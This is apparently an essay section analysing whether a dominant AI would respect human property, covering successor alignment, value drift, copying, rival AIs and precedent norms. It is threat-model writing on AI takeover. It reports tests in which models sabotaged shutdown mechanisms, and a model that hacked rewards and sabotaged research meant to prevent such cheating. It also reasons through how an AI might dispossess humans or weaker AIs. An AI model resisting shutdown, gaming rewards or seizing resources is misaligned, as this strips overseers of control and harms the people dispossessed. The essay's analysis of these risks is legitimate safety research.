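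### A hundred generations

Even a patient AI may eventually accept a small risk that its successor won't share its goals. Suppose each successor has a 99 percent chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, failures are independent, and lost goals never return. The original goals then have about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 generations. After 69 generations, they are more likely to have been lost than kept. A 99 percent chance of surviving all 100 would require a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per generation.

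The chance that the goals survive depends heavily on whether the risk in each generation is independent of the others. If the AI's method either always works or never does, and has a 99 percent chance of working, then the goals still have a 99 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. Later AIs might also be better at alignment than earlier ones. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved with each generation, the goals would have about a 98 percent chance of surviving however many generations followed. But the risk could grow if each AI surpassed its predecessor by more than the last one did.

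The AI can improve the chance that its goals survive by keeping a copy of the original and having it examine each successor before the handover. If the copy catches nine out of ten failures, the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per generation, and the chance that the goals survive 100 generations rises from 37 to about 90 percent. If it catches 99 out of 100, that chance is about 99 percent.

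Comparing each successor with the original AI also catches changes too slow to notice from one generation to the next. Suppose the goals shift by 1 percent per generation, always in the same direction, and a test detects only differences above 2.5 percent. If each AI compares its successor only with itself, the test never detects the shift, whereas comparing each successor with the original reveals it at the third successor.

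The weakness of this method is that the original never becomes more capable. It may judge its immediate successors well but be a poor judge of a mind 50 generations ahead, which could easily recognise the test and give the expected answers. If the original catches nine in ten failures for the first ten generations and none after that, the chance that its goals survive all 100 generations is only about 40 percent, barely better than with no checks. The AI could let newer generations do the checking, but then it has to trust them. Any check has to happen before the successor takes control, since a successor that has acquired new goals will want to keep them.

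A remaining risk of 10 percent could still matter to a very rich AI. With a precedent effect of 0.7, the AI a hundred times as rich as all humans combined had reason to spare them unless its exposure was below about 1.5 percent, so the precedent argument would still hold if imperfect control over its successors left it with a 10 percent risk.

But the precedent effect of 0.7 came from a chain in which most agents had a reason to follow the norm. Suppose the fortieth AI in a lineage turns out to want staples, although its predecessor tried to make it want paperclips. The predecessor may also have tried to make it respect weaker agents, but it would have used the same methods that failed for paperclips. The staple AI inherits a dominant position, so no rival can punish it. It will spare its predecessor only if that leads to more staples, and it will only if some later agent that doesn't want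 staples might judge the staple AI by its record. If the staple AI has learned to control its own successors, it has no such agent to fear. If the earlier AI believes that only one stray successor in twenty would care about its record, its precedent effect can't exceed 0.05. With an exposure of 0.1, the product d × p × q then falls below 0.005. Even the AI that is a hundred times as rich as all humans needs a product of 0.01 to gain from sparing them, so it does better to take what they have.

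## Whether self-modification and copying leave an AI something to fear

An AI that can't trust the successors it might build can instead become the stronger agent itself, by upgrading its own program or running more copies of it. If every later and stronger agent is still the same AI, the first condition of the precedent argument seems to fail, because the AI never faces an agent stronger than itself.

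### Upgrades for AIs and for humans

Assadi raised this difficulty himself on AXRP. The A AIs in his example respect property because they expect to become obsolete. If engineers could keep upgrading them as the economy advanced, the AIs would never have to live off their savings. Assadi asked why engineers couldn't keep upgrading humans too, so they could keep working.

Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade than human brains. Developers can record an AI's training data and settings and look at all of its artificial neurons, which nobody can do with a living brain. Assadi asked about a digital emulation of a human brain, and Filan agreed that it would share most of these advantages. But the brain didn't evolve to accept updates, and uploading it wouldn't change its design. Engineers can design an AI so that its parts are easy to understand or replace. Filan admitted that they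 haven't been doing so, since most progress has come from making networks bigger and more confusing.

Filan's answer is stronger for an AI that can redesign itself, because such an AI would have good reason to make later upgrades easy. Assadi's question also doesn't address who would pay to upgrade humans. A dominant AI that wants paperclips would get more of them by spending the money on itself. Even if humans could be upgraded in principle, they might still be weak when the AI decides whether to take their property.

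### When an upgrade changes the goals

An upgraded AI may still lose its values through value drift, an unintended change in its goals. Assadi pointed out that neither brains nor neural networks store their values separately, so engineers can't simply leave the values alone while improving the rest.

Suppose Salib's wire-bending AI owns a thousand factories, and an upgrade makes it prefer to cast paperclips instead. The altered AI will want to keep its new goal. It still runs on the same machines and legally owns the same factories, but judged by its original goal, all of them are now wasted.

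The protective norm would not have helped, because nobody has killed the AI or taken its factories. The earlier self no longer exists as a separate agent that anyone could spare. It needed a rule that protected its purposes, as a charitable trust keeps money for a cause after the donor has died. The AI could have put half its factories into a trust that was only allowed to bend wire. But if the altered AI is dominant, nobody can enforce the trust against it.

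An AI would approve of changing its goals if it expected the change to serve its original goals better. Bostrom suggested that such a change could win partners' trust. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that it could also help the AI make better threats or resist blackmail.

The norm could be more useful to an AI that stores a copy of itself before each upgrade, because the stored version is a weaker agent that the upgraded one could choose to spare. Suppose the AI sets aside 100 of its 1,000 factories for the stored version to use if the upgrade goes wrong, which it thinks has a 5 percent chance of happening. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a precedent effect of 0.7, upholding the norm is worth 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 100, or about 3.3 factories. If humans own more than that, the AI gains more by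 taking their property.

The altered AI could also preserve every file of the stored version but never run it, which would keep that version safe without letting it pursue its goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a promise like Anthropic's to keep its models' weights gives an AI a reason to accept shutdown only if whatever survives shares its goals. If an AI's goals depend on the memory and instructions of one long conversation, the weights alone may not preserve them.

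The altered AI might still have a selfish reason to look after the stored version. It will probably upgrade again, and its own stored version will then depend on a successor that may have different goals. This is the chain game played by successive versions of one AI. But a later version cares most about how each AI treated its stored predecessors, and an AI can treat them perfectly while robbing humans.

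### "Metal I bend" and "metal anyone bends"

Copying raises a similar problem, because two copies can start with the same goal and still want different things. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If an AI has the indexical goal "bend as much metal as I can", metal that its copy bends doesn't count toward that goal, though it would count toward the impersonal goal "get as much metal bent as possible".

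Salib argues that training tends to produce self-referring goals. Whether such goals make every new copy a competitor depends on what "I" means to the copy. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to design a selfish agent, and each leads to a different result when an AI copies itself. If the AI cares about what its own sensors register, the copy will care about a different set of sensors and the two will compete. If its goal contains a detailed description of one particular machine, the copy inherits that description and works for the original. An AI of the third design starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed what it has, so its copies would begin as allies and become rivals as their experiences diverged.

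There is also a case for expecting impersonal goals. The AI researcher Alex Meinke argued in an online comment that a model's early training on text may favour goals about the real world over goals about its own current task. As mild evidence, Meinke cited a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then sabotaged research meant to prevent such cheating, apparently to make reward easier for its future instances to get. Developers also train models to hand work to copies of themselves and to continue from summaries when their memory fills up. A model does better at these tasks if it treats the other instances' success as its own, and Meinke thinks models currently get much more of this training than training in which they compete with one another.

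Both kinds of training could affect the same model. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that an AI seeking reward only within its current task would face conflict between its instances, while one with longer-term ambitions would probably cooperate with other instances of itself. Even copies with an impersonal goal might not act well as a group. Salib notes that corporations and governments often act in ways their members don't want.

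### Two copies and one upgrade

Suppose two copies of an AI each run a factory that receives 100 tonnes of wire a year. Each bends 80 tonnes and wastes the rest. One copy then gets an upgrade that lets it bend all 100 tonnes. It could also run the other factory just as well, but if it had to seize that factory by force, the damage would limit production there to 60 tonnes.

| What happens | Bent by the old copy | Bent by the upgraded copy | Total |
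|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy keeps its factory | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| The old copy hands its factory over | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The upgraded copy seizes the factory | 0 | 160 | 160 |

If both copies have the impersonal goal, both want the total of 200 tonnes, so the old copy hands over its factory and doesn't mind being switched off. It has nothing to fear from the upgraded copy, and a norm that made each copy keep its own factory would just lower the total by 20 tonnes a year.

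If both copies have the self-referring goal, the old copy refuses to hand over its factory. The upgraded copy gains 60 tonnes by seizing it, and the old copy loses everything. Before they knew which would get the upgrade, both would have preferred a rule against seizures, because with equal chances of being upgraded, each could expect 90 tonnes a year under the rule and 80 without it. They could write the rule into both programs while these were still identical, but they would also need to make sure it survived the upgrade.

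Precedent wouldn't restrain the upgraded copy here, because once it had seized the other factory there would be no rival copy left to fear. It might restrain a copy among many others. Suppose there are a thousand copies, and each new upgrade goes to one of them at random. A copy that robs its neighbour gains 60 tonnes a year, but the next upgrade will almost certainly go to another copy, which could take the robber's original 100. With a discount factor of 0.95, a copy does better by leaving its neighbour alone if the precedent effect is above about 0.63. The students in the Pension Game had a precedent effect of only 0.31. The effect might be stronger among copies, since each can predict the others by asking what it would do in their place.

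### How current models treat their copies

Tests of language models give some hints about whether an AI would count its copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues discuss shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The result fits that conclusion, but the warning also made shutdown sound more final, which could have increased resistance on its own.

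Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested the question more directly. Models in a simulated economy had to pay 10 credits a round for computing, and the simulation shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and a partner. In two versions of the test, the partner shared the model's entire conversation up to that point. One prompt described this partner as a "continuation" of the model and the other as a "fork".

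GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if a continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but it almost never did so when only the word "continuation" was changed to "fork". It was also willing to let a continuation shut down in return for 100 extra credits of its own. With a continuation, it behaved as if it wanted the largest total for the pair, like the copies with an impersonal goal in the factory example.

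Claude Fable 5.1 valued most partners' credits as much as its own, whether or not the partners were copies of it, and would let itself shut down to keep a partner running. It was less generous to a partner that spent its spare credits on video games.

In another version of the test, the models were told that the researchers would run it many times and judge them by their average credits. This gives a model more reason to cooperate with copies, whose choices it can predict. Fable started to favour its copies, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative and mostly tried to maximise their own immediate credits. Being able to predict a copy therefore doesn't guarantee a high precedent effect.

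Perrault and Wilder warn that current models behave differently depending on how a task is framed, and that results from such a simple simulation may not carry over to other settings. They also separate two motives that lead to the same behaviour while copies agree. If the copies' interests conflict, a model that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping, while one that helps only because the copy shares its goals should stop. That difference could decide whether an old copy survives when an upgraded copy's goals have drifted.

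### Clans and superorganisms

Economists and futurists have thought about societies of copies mainly when discussing uploads, or ems. Hanson calls all the ems that descend from one human a "clan", according to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blog review of *The Age of Em*. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour clans whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a clan could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a copy for a one-hour job, then delete that copy and start a fresh one for the next job. Ordinary ems would try to escape this arrangement. Frequent deletion would also leave the copies little time to develop different values. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent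 software in general.

Shulman added that even an em that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make its copies care about each other. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C also care equally about each other. In the factory example, an AI that regards both future copies as itself would want them to produce 200 tonnes together. Before copying itself, it should try to replace "the metal I bend" with "the metal any of my copies bend". To do this safely, it needs enough control over its goals, which is again the problem of alignment.

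Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to them, and merging what they have learned into one mind may be impossible. A clan that keeps restarting from the same saved copy gives up much of this specialised skill, and finding and removing differences in values could also be expensive. Hanson thought that copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property rights, contracts and trade. They could agree before copying on what each would own, and that a copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson also predicted that firms and cities would guard against clan nepotism, because favouritism would often put copies in jobs that don't suit them.

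Such agreements may not hold when a copy's time runs out. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, another review of Hanson's book, doubts his expectation that copies would accept being ended, since each would be a full mind with its own identity. It adds that short-lived copies would have too little energy and computing time to organise much of a rebellion. The arrangement would then last because the copies were too weak to resist, whether or not they agreed with it.

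Members of Shulman's superorganism don't mind deletion, so they don't need a protective norm, but Hanson's copies do, and they might use a law that protects humans too. Hanson argued that ems need property rights against other clans anyway, so applying the same rights within a clan takes little extra effort. But a dominant AI has no other clans to deal with, so if its copies needed rules, they could write ones that cover only themselves.

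### A rule for one family

In these cases, the AIs with something to fear are copies whose goals refer to themselves and versions whose later selves may want something else. A rule that no version of the AI may destroy or rob another would protect them. Because the rule depends on ancestry, it would still protect them after their goals diverged, unlike a rule that covers only like-minded agents. It would also be fairly easy to apply. Filan noted that access to AIs' training histories would make it easier to tell how alike they are, and copies could use the same histories to check for a common ancestor.

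Humans would fail that check. If the rule also protected humans, each copy would give up its share of what the copies could take from them, and the copies would be safer only if robbing humans led them to rob one another. Self-modification and copying therefore give an AI reason to adopt at most a norm protecting versions of itself, although it might be hard to keep the norm that narrow.

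## Whether rival AIs bring back the need for a norm

An AI that controls its successors, upgrades and copies perfectly can still lose everything to an AI that somebody else built. Suppose five lineages have different goals, and each passes its goals on without error. If all five are equally likely to end up strongest, each has an 80 percent chance of ending up behind a rival. If the strongest is able to dispossess the others in half of these cases, each lineage has an exposure, p, of 0.4. A dominant AI with the same control over its successors would have an exposure of zero.

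With a discount factor of 0.95 and a precedent effect of 0.7, d × p × q is then about 0.27. That is too low for the chain game, where sparing the weak requires 0.5, but far above the 0.01 required for an AI a hundred times as rich as all humans combined.

Loyal successors can even strengthen the precedent argument when there are rivals. In the chain game, cooperation unravelled once agent 7 could control every agent after it, because no independent players were left. Rival lineages remain independent of each other no matter how well each controls its own successors. A lineage that keeps its goals has more reason to care about losses a thousand years away, because it will still want the same things then. If a rival robs it today, it may recover and retaliate, which no agent in the chain can do.

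### How rivalry can end

Exposure falls again if the rivals merge, for instance by building a treaty AI. It can also fall if they remain separate, because two AIs may leave each other alone as long as each could destroy the other's factories after any attack. Neither expects to be weak, so neither needs a norm protecting the weak, and they could divide human property between them without upsetting the balance of power. The norm is most useful to AIs that expect one of them to become strong enough to rob the rest but don't know which one.

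A leading AI might also attack its rivals before they can overtake it. Powell (2004) found that when bargaining actors can impose a division by force, large, rapid changes in their relative power can lead to waste that all of them would prefer to avoid.

For example, suppose two AIs own 100 factories between them, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the other 80. The first AI has an 80 percent chance of winning today but only a 20 percent chance after its rival's next upgrade. If it fights now, it can expect 64 factories. The rival would promise to leave it 70 in return for peace, since the remaining 30 is more than the 16 the rival could expect from a war today. But after the upgrade, the first AI could expect only 16 from fighting, so the rival would have little reason to leave it more than that. The first AI attacks now because it can't rely on the promise.

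If the AI's chance of winning were to fall only to 75 percent, it could still expect 60 factories from a later war. Peace would save 20 factories, so a deal could give it more than 64. Slow changes in the lead are therefore better for the norm than fast ones. After a fast change, the AI that struck first may have no rival left to judge what it did.

### Strikes by weaker AIs

A protective norm might survive even if the strongest AIs could never be outclassed. Filan and Assadi considered such a case on AXRP, in which the best possible AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 percent, and humans do no work. The best AIs have an exposure of zero, so they cannot be afraid of being next.

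Assadi argued that the weaker AIs would be afraid, as the A AIs were in his earlier example. If the best AIs took the humans' property, the weaker ones might strike or refuse to work for the same wages. The best AIs could survive a strike, but the extra cost of labour might exceed what they had taken.

To estimate the cost of that fear, suppose the weaker AIs produce goods worth 40 a year and receive 30 in wages, so the best AIs gain 10 from employing them. If the best AIs take the humans' property, the weaker AIs think there is a 20 percent chance that they will lose their savings too. To be as well off on average, they need 125 in wages for every 100 they earned before. The wage bill rises from 30 to 37.5, so robbing the humans pays only if their property yields more than 7.5 a year. On this argument, humans are safest when they own little. The argument also assumes that the weaker AIs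 want to save, because an AI that spends its wages at once on computing time has little to lose from later confiscation.

Filan replied that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. The rest of the United States could not turn Alaskans into copies of its best workers by conquering Alaska, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to ruin than land, so weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal.

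Filan expected the owners of very valuable computers to make them harder to break. Assadi pointed out that people probably put less effort into protecting the average computer than they once did. Early machines filled locked rooms, while he has dropped his own computer many times. Filan noted that Assadi's computer is not an important one. They agreed the question was open. An AI like today's Claude probably couldn't destroy itself, but Assadi was imagining millions of AIs with jobs, bank accounts and a strong motive to make the threat credible.

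In the example, suppose copies of the best AIs could produce 60 a year on the captured computers and needed no wages. The weaker AIs would then have to be able to destroy five sixths of the computers to make the attack pointless, and even then the best AIs might eventually build replacements. But if the copies were badly suited to the work and produced only 15 a year, the threat to destroy a third of the computers would be enough.

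Assadi thought the copies might well be badly suited to the work. Nobody wants to run a huge model for a simple, repetitive job, so even the best possible economy might need small ones. If the best AIs killed the current small models, they would have to build more. Filan accepted this. But the new models need not want wages or property. An AI that can't safely build a successor more capable than itself may still be able to build a small worker that shares its goals, because a small worker is much easier to test and understand. It could then replace the weaker AIs with loyal ones and no longer have to worry about a strike.

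So the outcome depends mainly on whether the weaker AIs have something that the best AIs can neither seize nor reproduce. The weaker AIs also have to be able to organise a strike, even though each would prefer to keep its wages while the others strike. This would be less of a problem if most were copies of one model that acted together. Assadi said on AXRP that the property argument has to rely on the threat of a strike once the best AIs have nothing to fear from further progress in coordination. On these assumptions, the threat is strong while the weaker AIs are scarce and specialised, but becomes weak once the best AIs can build replacements.

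Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize property, but if 200 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one will try is 63 percent. Once one succeeds, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi suggested that AIs would police each other to protect the system, as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president, Andrew Jackson, who abandoned the agreements with the Cherokees.

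According to Guive Assadi's essay, Jackson's decision also made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. Third parties did react to the broken precedent, but too late to help the Cherokees, and their reaction did not stop the United States from taking the rest of the continent. In the 60/40 case, the AIs most able to police theft are the ones with a motive to steal.

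### When robbing humans reduces what they produce

Rival AIs might also restrain one another by competing for things that humans make. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a very powerful AI with no concern for humans would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. On this view, the worst outcome also requires that humans can't credibly punish the AI, that they have nowhere else to go, and that the AI cares little about the future. Thompson assumes that the AI can control any agents it creates, so the argument doesn't depend on the difficulty of making loyal successors.

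In the model, the AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If a government can punish theft, and letting a theft go would do more harm than punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys. Thompson then removes the government's power and adds equally strong AIs nearby. Humans can respond to theft by moving some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI can take everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that humans prefer to stay.

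Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. It does better to skim when

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI gains 4 this year by taking everything, but loses 4 every year after that. It skims instead if its discount factor is at least 0.5.

The same inequality applies if one AI controls the whole world and humans can't leave. In that case, humans produce less after a theft because they have lost the means or the motive to work. A patient AI would therefore tax them instead, as a dictator who expects to rule for a long time might. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan.

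In the last version, the AI has only one opportunity to take from humans. The humans produce just enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal, and promise to produce extra zinc if the AI pays in advance. If that zinc would be worth 5 to the AI now and its next best option is worth 4, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than 20 percent. If it is less patient, it ignores the humans.

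All three versions in which humans can't punish the AI require humans to produce something it wants. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. The AI may be better than humans at mining zinc but have even more valuable uses for its computing power, so it leaves the mining to them. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that humans can earn a living, though. If the land and energy that support a miner could instead support a machine that digs more zinc, the AI gains by replacing the miner.

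In the future Assadi describes, humans live off their property and produce nothing. Suppose the AI takes their zinc mines and its machines go on extracting 10 a year. Then s equals S, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no amount of patience makes skimming worthwhile. A patient AI has more to gain from theft, because it will benefit from the mines for longer.

Leaving doesn't reliably protect people either. It helps only if a rival takes less than the local AI and the local AI can't stop people from leaving. Thompson says a rival could take less if it wants less zinc, is kinder, or is better suited to stealing. Even then, people can't take their land with them. Thompson acknowledges that AIs that collude could leave humans with no way to leave.

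The model also sets a low standard for avoiding catastrophe. Thompson says the reasoning extends to slavery, under which a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. The paper suggests that an AI that doesn't need human products would have little reason to steal, and that humans might pay it to pollute less. But such an AI could still want humans' land and metal, and humans would have little to offer that it couldn't take.

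The AI holds back only to avoid losing output, so none of this relies on precedent. When humans produce something valuable, rivalry makes the loss worse, because people who leave take their output to a competitor. That gives the AI another reason to treat them well, but this reason weakens as machines take over human work.

### Parties that expect to lose power

Human politics provides some evidence about how rulers behave when they expect rivals to replace them. The analogy is limited because a party that loses an election still has voters and may return to office, while an obsolete AI may never regain its position.

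*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) describes two parties in an endless series of periods, in each of which the party in power decides how to divide a fixed pie. The parties' strength changes at random, with odds that depend on their present strength. The ruling party may leave its opponent a share if it expects similar treatment when it loses power. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger than it is now at any time since it last came to power.

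A much simpler version shows how restraint depends on the chance of staying in power. Two parties divide 100 units a year, and each values its share by the square root, so that the first few units matter most. If either party ever breaks the agreement, whoever is in power takes everything from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95, the ruling party will leave its opponent the following amounts, up to an equal split:

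| Chance of staying in power next year | Units it will leave its opponent |
|---|---|
| 96 percent or less | 50 |
| 98 percent | 26 |
| 99 percent | 10 |
| 100 percent | 0 |

A ruling party shows less restraint as it grows surer of staying in power, but most of the drop comes when it is almost certain to stay. A party with a 96 percent chance of surviving each year stays in power for 25 years on average, and it will still share equally. Similarly, an AI could be fairly confident of keeping its lead and still have a reason to compromise with its rivals, unless it was nearly certain.

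This result depends on the square roots. A party that valued the hundredth unit as much as the first, as a paperclip maximiser may, would gain nothing from a steadier income, so it would take everything when in power. It would gain from sharing only if conflict were wasteful, as in the chain game, where the victim loses more than the exploiter gains.

*The dynamics of political compromise* finds that requiring a supermajority, which is a formal limit on power, can lead to less compromise. One plausible reason is that a party with legal protection while out of office has less to fear from its opponent's revenge. Similarly, an AI whose savings were already secure would have less reason to maintain a norm that protected everyone.

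Rulers may also be able to change what their successors inherit. In *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, parties that alternate in office are tempted to overspend. If they can't borrow, stronger competition helps them agree to spend less. If they can issue debt, strong competition can make the agreement collapse, because a party can spend now and leave its opponent to repay the debt. A leading AI that expected to lose its position could similarly use up scarce materials, damage computers or launch spacecraft that its rivals could never recall. Frequent changes of leadership therefore help the norm only if there are limits on how much a leader can change what the next one inherits.

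Courts provide more direct evidence, because a ruling party can often interfere with judges and sometimes chooses not to. According to the insurance theory of judicial independence, the party leaves judges alone so that they will protect it after it loses office. In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, J. Mark Ramseyer (1994) argued that politicians will leave judges alone only if they expect elections to continue and don't expect to keep winning them. Ramseyer contrasted the United States, where the parties alternate in power and mostly leave federal judges alone, with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 to 1993. Japanese judges whose rulings displeased the government risked worse postings.

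Matthew Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns* (2003) models the theory formally. In the model, parties respect independent courts if political competition is strong enough, the judges' rulings are moderate enough, and the parties care enough about the future and dislike risk. In data from many countries, Stephenson found that competition and judicial independence tended to go together, though apparently only where democracy was fairly stable. A party gains nothing by respecting the courts if it thinks its opponent will abolish them anyway.

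This evidence supports the part of the precedent argument that links restraint to exposure. A comparison of countries can't show that competition caused the restraint, since a country with a strong legal tradition may have both. The result for stable democracies suggests that AIs would need to expect their rivalry to continue under the same rules for it to restrain them. Independent courts can protect people who will never hold power, but AIs might build courts that hear cases only from AIs.

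### How close the leading developers are

As of late 2026, no leading developer has released a model far ahead of its rivals' best, and models that anyone can download are only months behind. This makes it harder for one lineage to stop all the others, since it would have to find every downloaded copy as well as the copies the companies hold.

A close race among released models is weak evidence of how many independent AIs there will be. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, and a thousand firms that all use the same two models might have only two lineages of AI among them. If AIs from different developers turned out to have similar goals, they would have less to fear from each other, so exposure could be low even if no company was dominant.

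A short lead could also become decisive if progress sped up. At the speed of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a four-month lead would equal about seventeen years of ordinary progress. Assadi considers such a speedup unlikely. We can't judge from the present gap whether he is right, because people still direct the research behind it and the supply of chips limits that research.

### Stronger outsiders

Even an AI that had defeated every rival on Earth couldn't be sure that nothing stronger existed elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over the cosmos. It could consist of advanced alien civilisations, gods, or the makers of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilisations.

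A host could have its own norms, and a new superintelligence might have selfish as well as moral reasons to follow them. The AI might one day meet members of the host, or already live in a simulation they control. Even a host that could never reach the AI might influence it, provided the AI cares about what happens in distant places. The host could predict whether the AI behaves well and, if it does, do more of what the AI wants in those places.

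Sparing humans could take so little of a dominant AI's resources that even a very small chance of meeting such a host would matter. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), written for future AIs to read, tries to persuade them of this and suggests that an AI could spend one millionth of its resources on humans. If the AI stood to lose everything else, sparing humans would be worthwhile as long as d × p × q exceeded one in a million. An exposure of one in a thousand and a precedent effect of one in a hundred would give ten times that, provided the AI cared as much about the distant future as about the present. If it discounted losses by 1 percent a century and expected to meet the host in a million years, the product would be practically zero.

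The host also has to learn how the AI behaved. Aliens who arrive a million years later may find no trace of humans and only the records the AI chose to keep. A simulator could have a complete record. In one version of this idea, which Turchin credits to Rolf Nelson, the simulator is a future AI friendly to humans. In 2007, Nelson promised that if people built such an AI, it would run copies of possible hostile AIs in simulations and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't a copy. But it might doubt that anyone would keep the promise, or that a friendly AI could copy it accurately when humans had failed to build one.

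Without a record, the host would have to predict the AI's behaviour. Filan and Assadi discussed this on AXRP as "acausal coordination", in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices. Assadi accepted that this could work if one agent knew enough about the other to simulate it, but rejected cooperating with beings one knows nothing about, since for any being that would reward an action, one can imagine another that would punish it. Filan thought evolution made some kinds of beings more likely than others, so an agent could reason about civilisations that had arisen in roughly the same way as its own, but Assadi considered that a very weak constraint.

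Whether the precedent effect is positive depends on the same disagreement. A host might favour AIs that spared their makers, favour those that wasted the fewest resources, or not care about humans at all. Turchin argues that these possibilities don't cancel out, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later but can't reverse the decision once it has killed them. This is a good reason for the AI to delay killing humans, though it could keep its options open by preserving a small population or a detailed record and still take everyone's property. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's idea needs better evidence about what superintelligent AIs and aliens would want, and whether they would come to think alike.

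A dominant AI could investigate some of this before deciding. Bostrom notes that selfish reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would lack. The AI might spare humans while searching the nearby galaxies, then take their property once it was confident that nobody there could ever threaten it. But it could not rule out a simulator this way, because a simulator could control what the search found.

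## Whether the norm would cover humans

An AI has some exposure, p, if it can't rule out a stronger rival, a disloyal successor or an unknown power in space. It would like such agents to follow a norm that protects it. Humans benefit only if the AI has to spare them to get that protection, so the precedent effect, q, depends on whom the stronger agent believes the norm covers.

### Where the line could fall

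The norm might cover members of one lineage, agents that can make verifiable commitments, or all weaker agents. Suppose an AI has taken everything humans own and then meets a stronger agent, which examines the AI's record.

| Whom the norm covers | What the stronger agent holds against the AI | Does robbing humans count? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of one lineage | Harm to its own ancestors, copies or descendants | No |
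| Agents that can make verifiable commitments | Harm to others whose promises it could have checked | No |
| All weaker agents | Harm to anyone it could overpower | Yes |

The AI may not know which norm the stronger agent follows. Suppose it gives the broadest norm a 10 percent chance. If sparing humans has a precedent effect of 0.7 under that norm and none under the others, the expected precedent effect is 0.07. With an exposure of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, d × p × q is about 0.007. The AI a hundred times as rich as all humans combined spares them only if this product is at least 0.01, so it robs them. If it were sure of the broadest norm, the product would be about 0.067 and it would spare them.

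Taken literally, the broadest norm also protects hens and mice. Assadi defends a narrower version, which covers anyone who can understand the rules of property and started out under the same legal system. Humans qualify because they can sign a contract and pay damages for breaking it. But they can't let others inspect their minds, so they would fail a test that required verifiable commitments. Much of the disagreement about whether the norm would cover humans is therefore about whether AIs would accept an ordinary promise or insist on one they could check.

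### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to exclude humans from the norm. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI robbing humans to a farmer taking a hen's eggs, which implies that the robbery would not damage the AI's reputation among other AIs. People never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of people from other cultures. Two AIs dividing the world between them would not need to agree that most of it belongs to humans who can't defend it.

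How much robbing humans reveals about an AI's honesty depends on how many honest and dishonest AIs do it. Suppose half of all AIs are honest in their dealings with other AIs, and that 90 percent of the honest ones and 95 percent of the dishonest ones rob humans. An AI known to have robbed humans then has a 49 percent chance of being honest, down from 50 percent. Similarly, a farmer's neighbours learn nothing about his honesty when he takes his hens' eggs, because nearly every farmer does. An AI known to have spared humans has a 67 percent chance of being honest, which seems a good reason to spare them. But if a rich AI gives up almost nothing by sparing humans, dishonest AIs can do it to look honest, and it then reveals very little. If nearly every AI spared humans, the few that robbed them would stand out. Either convention, robbing humans or sparing them, could therefore last.

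An AI that can inspect another AI's mind for plans to rob it has little need to know how that AI has treated humans. But if AIs stay as opaque as today's neural networks, they will have to judge each other more by past conduct, which might include their treatment of humans.

American slavery shows that a narrow norm can last. For generations, the law protected property among white people while allowing them to own black people. White owners did not generally conclude that they would be enslaved next, because they considered race a clear and permanent boundary.

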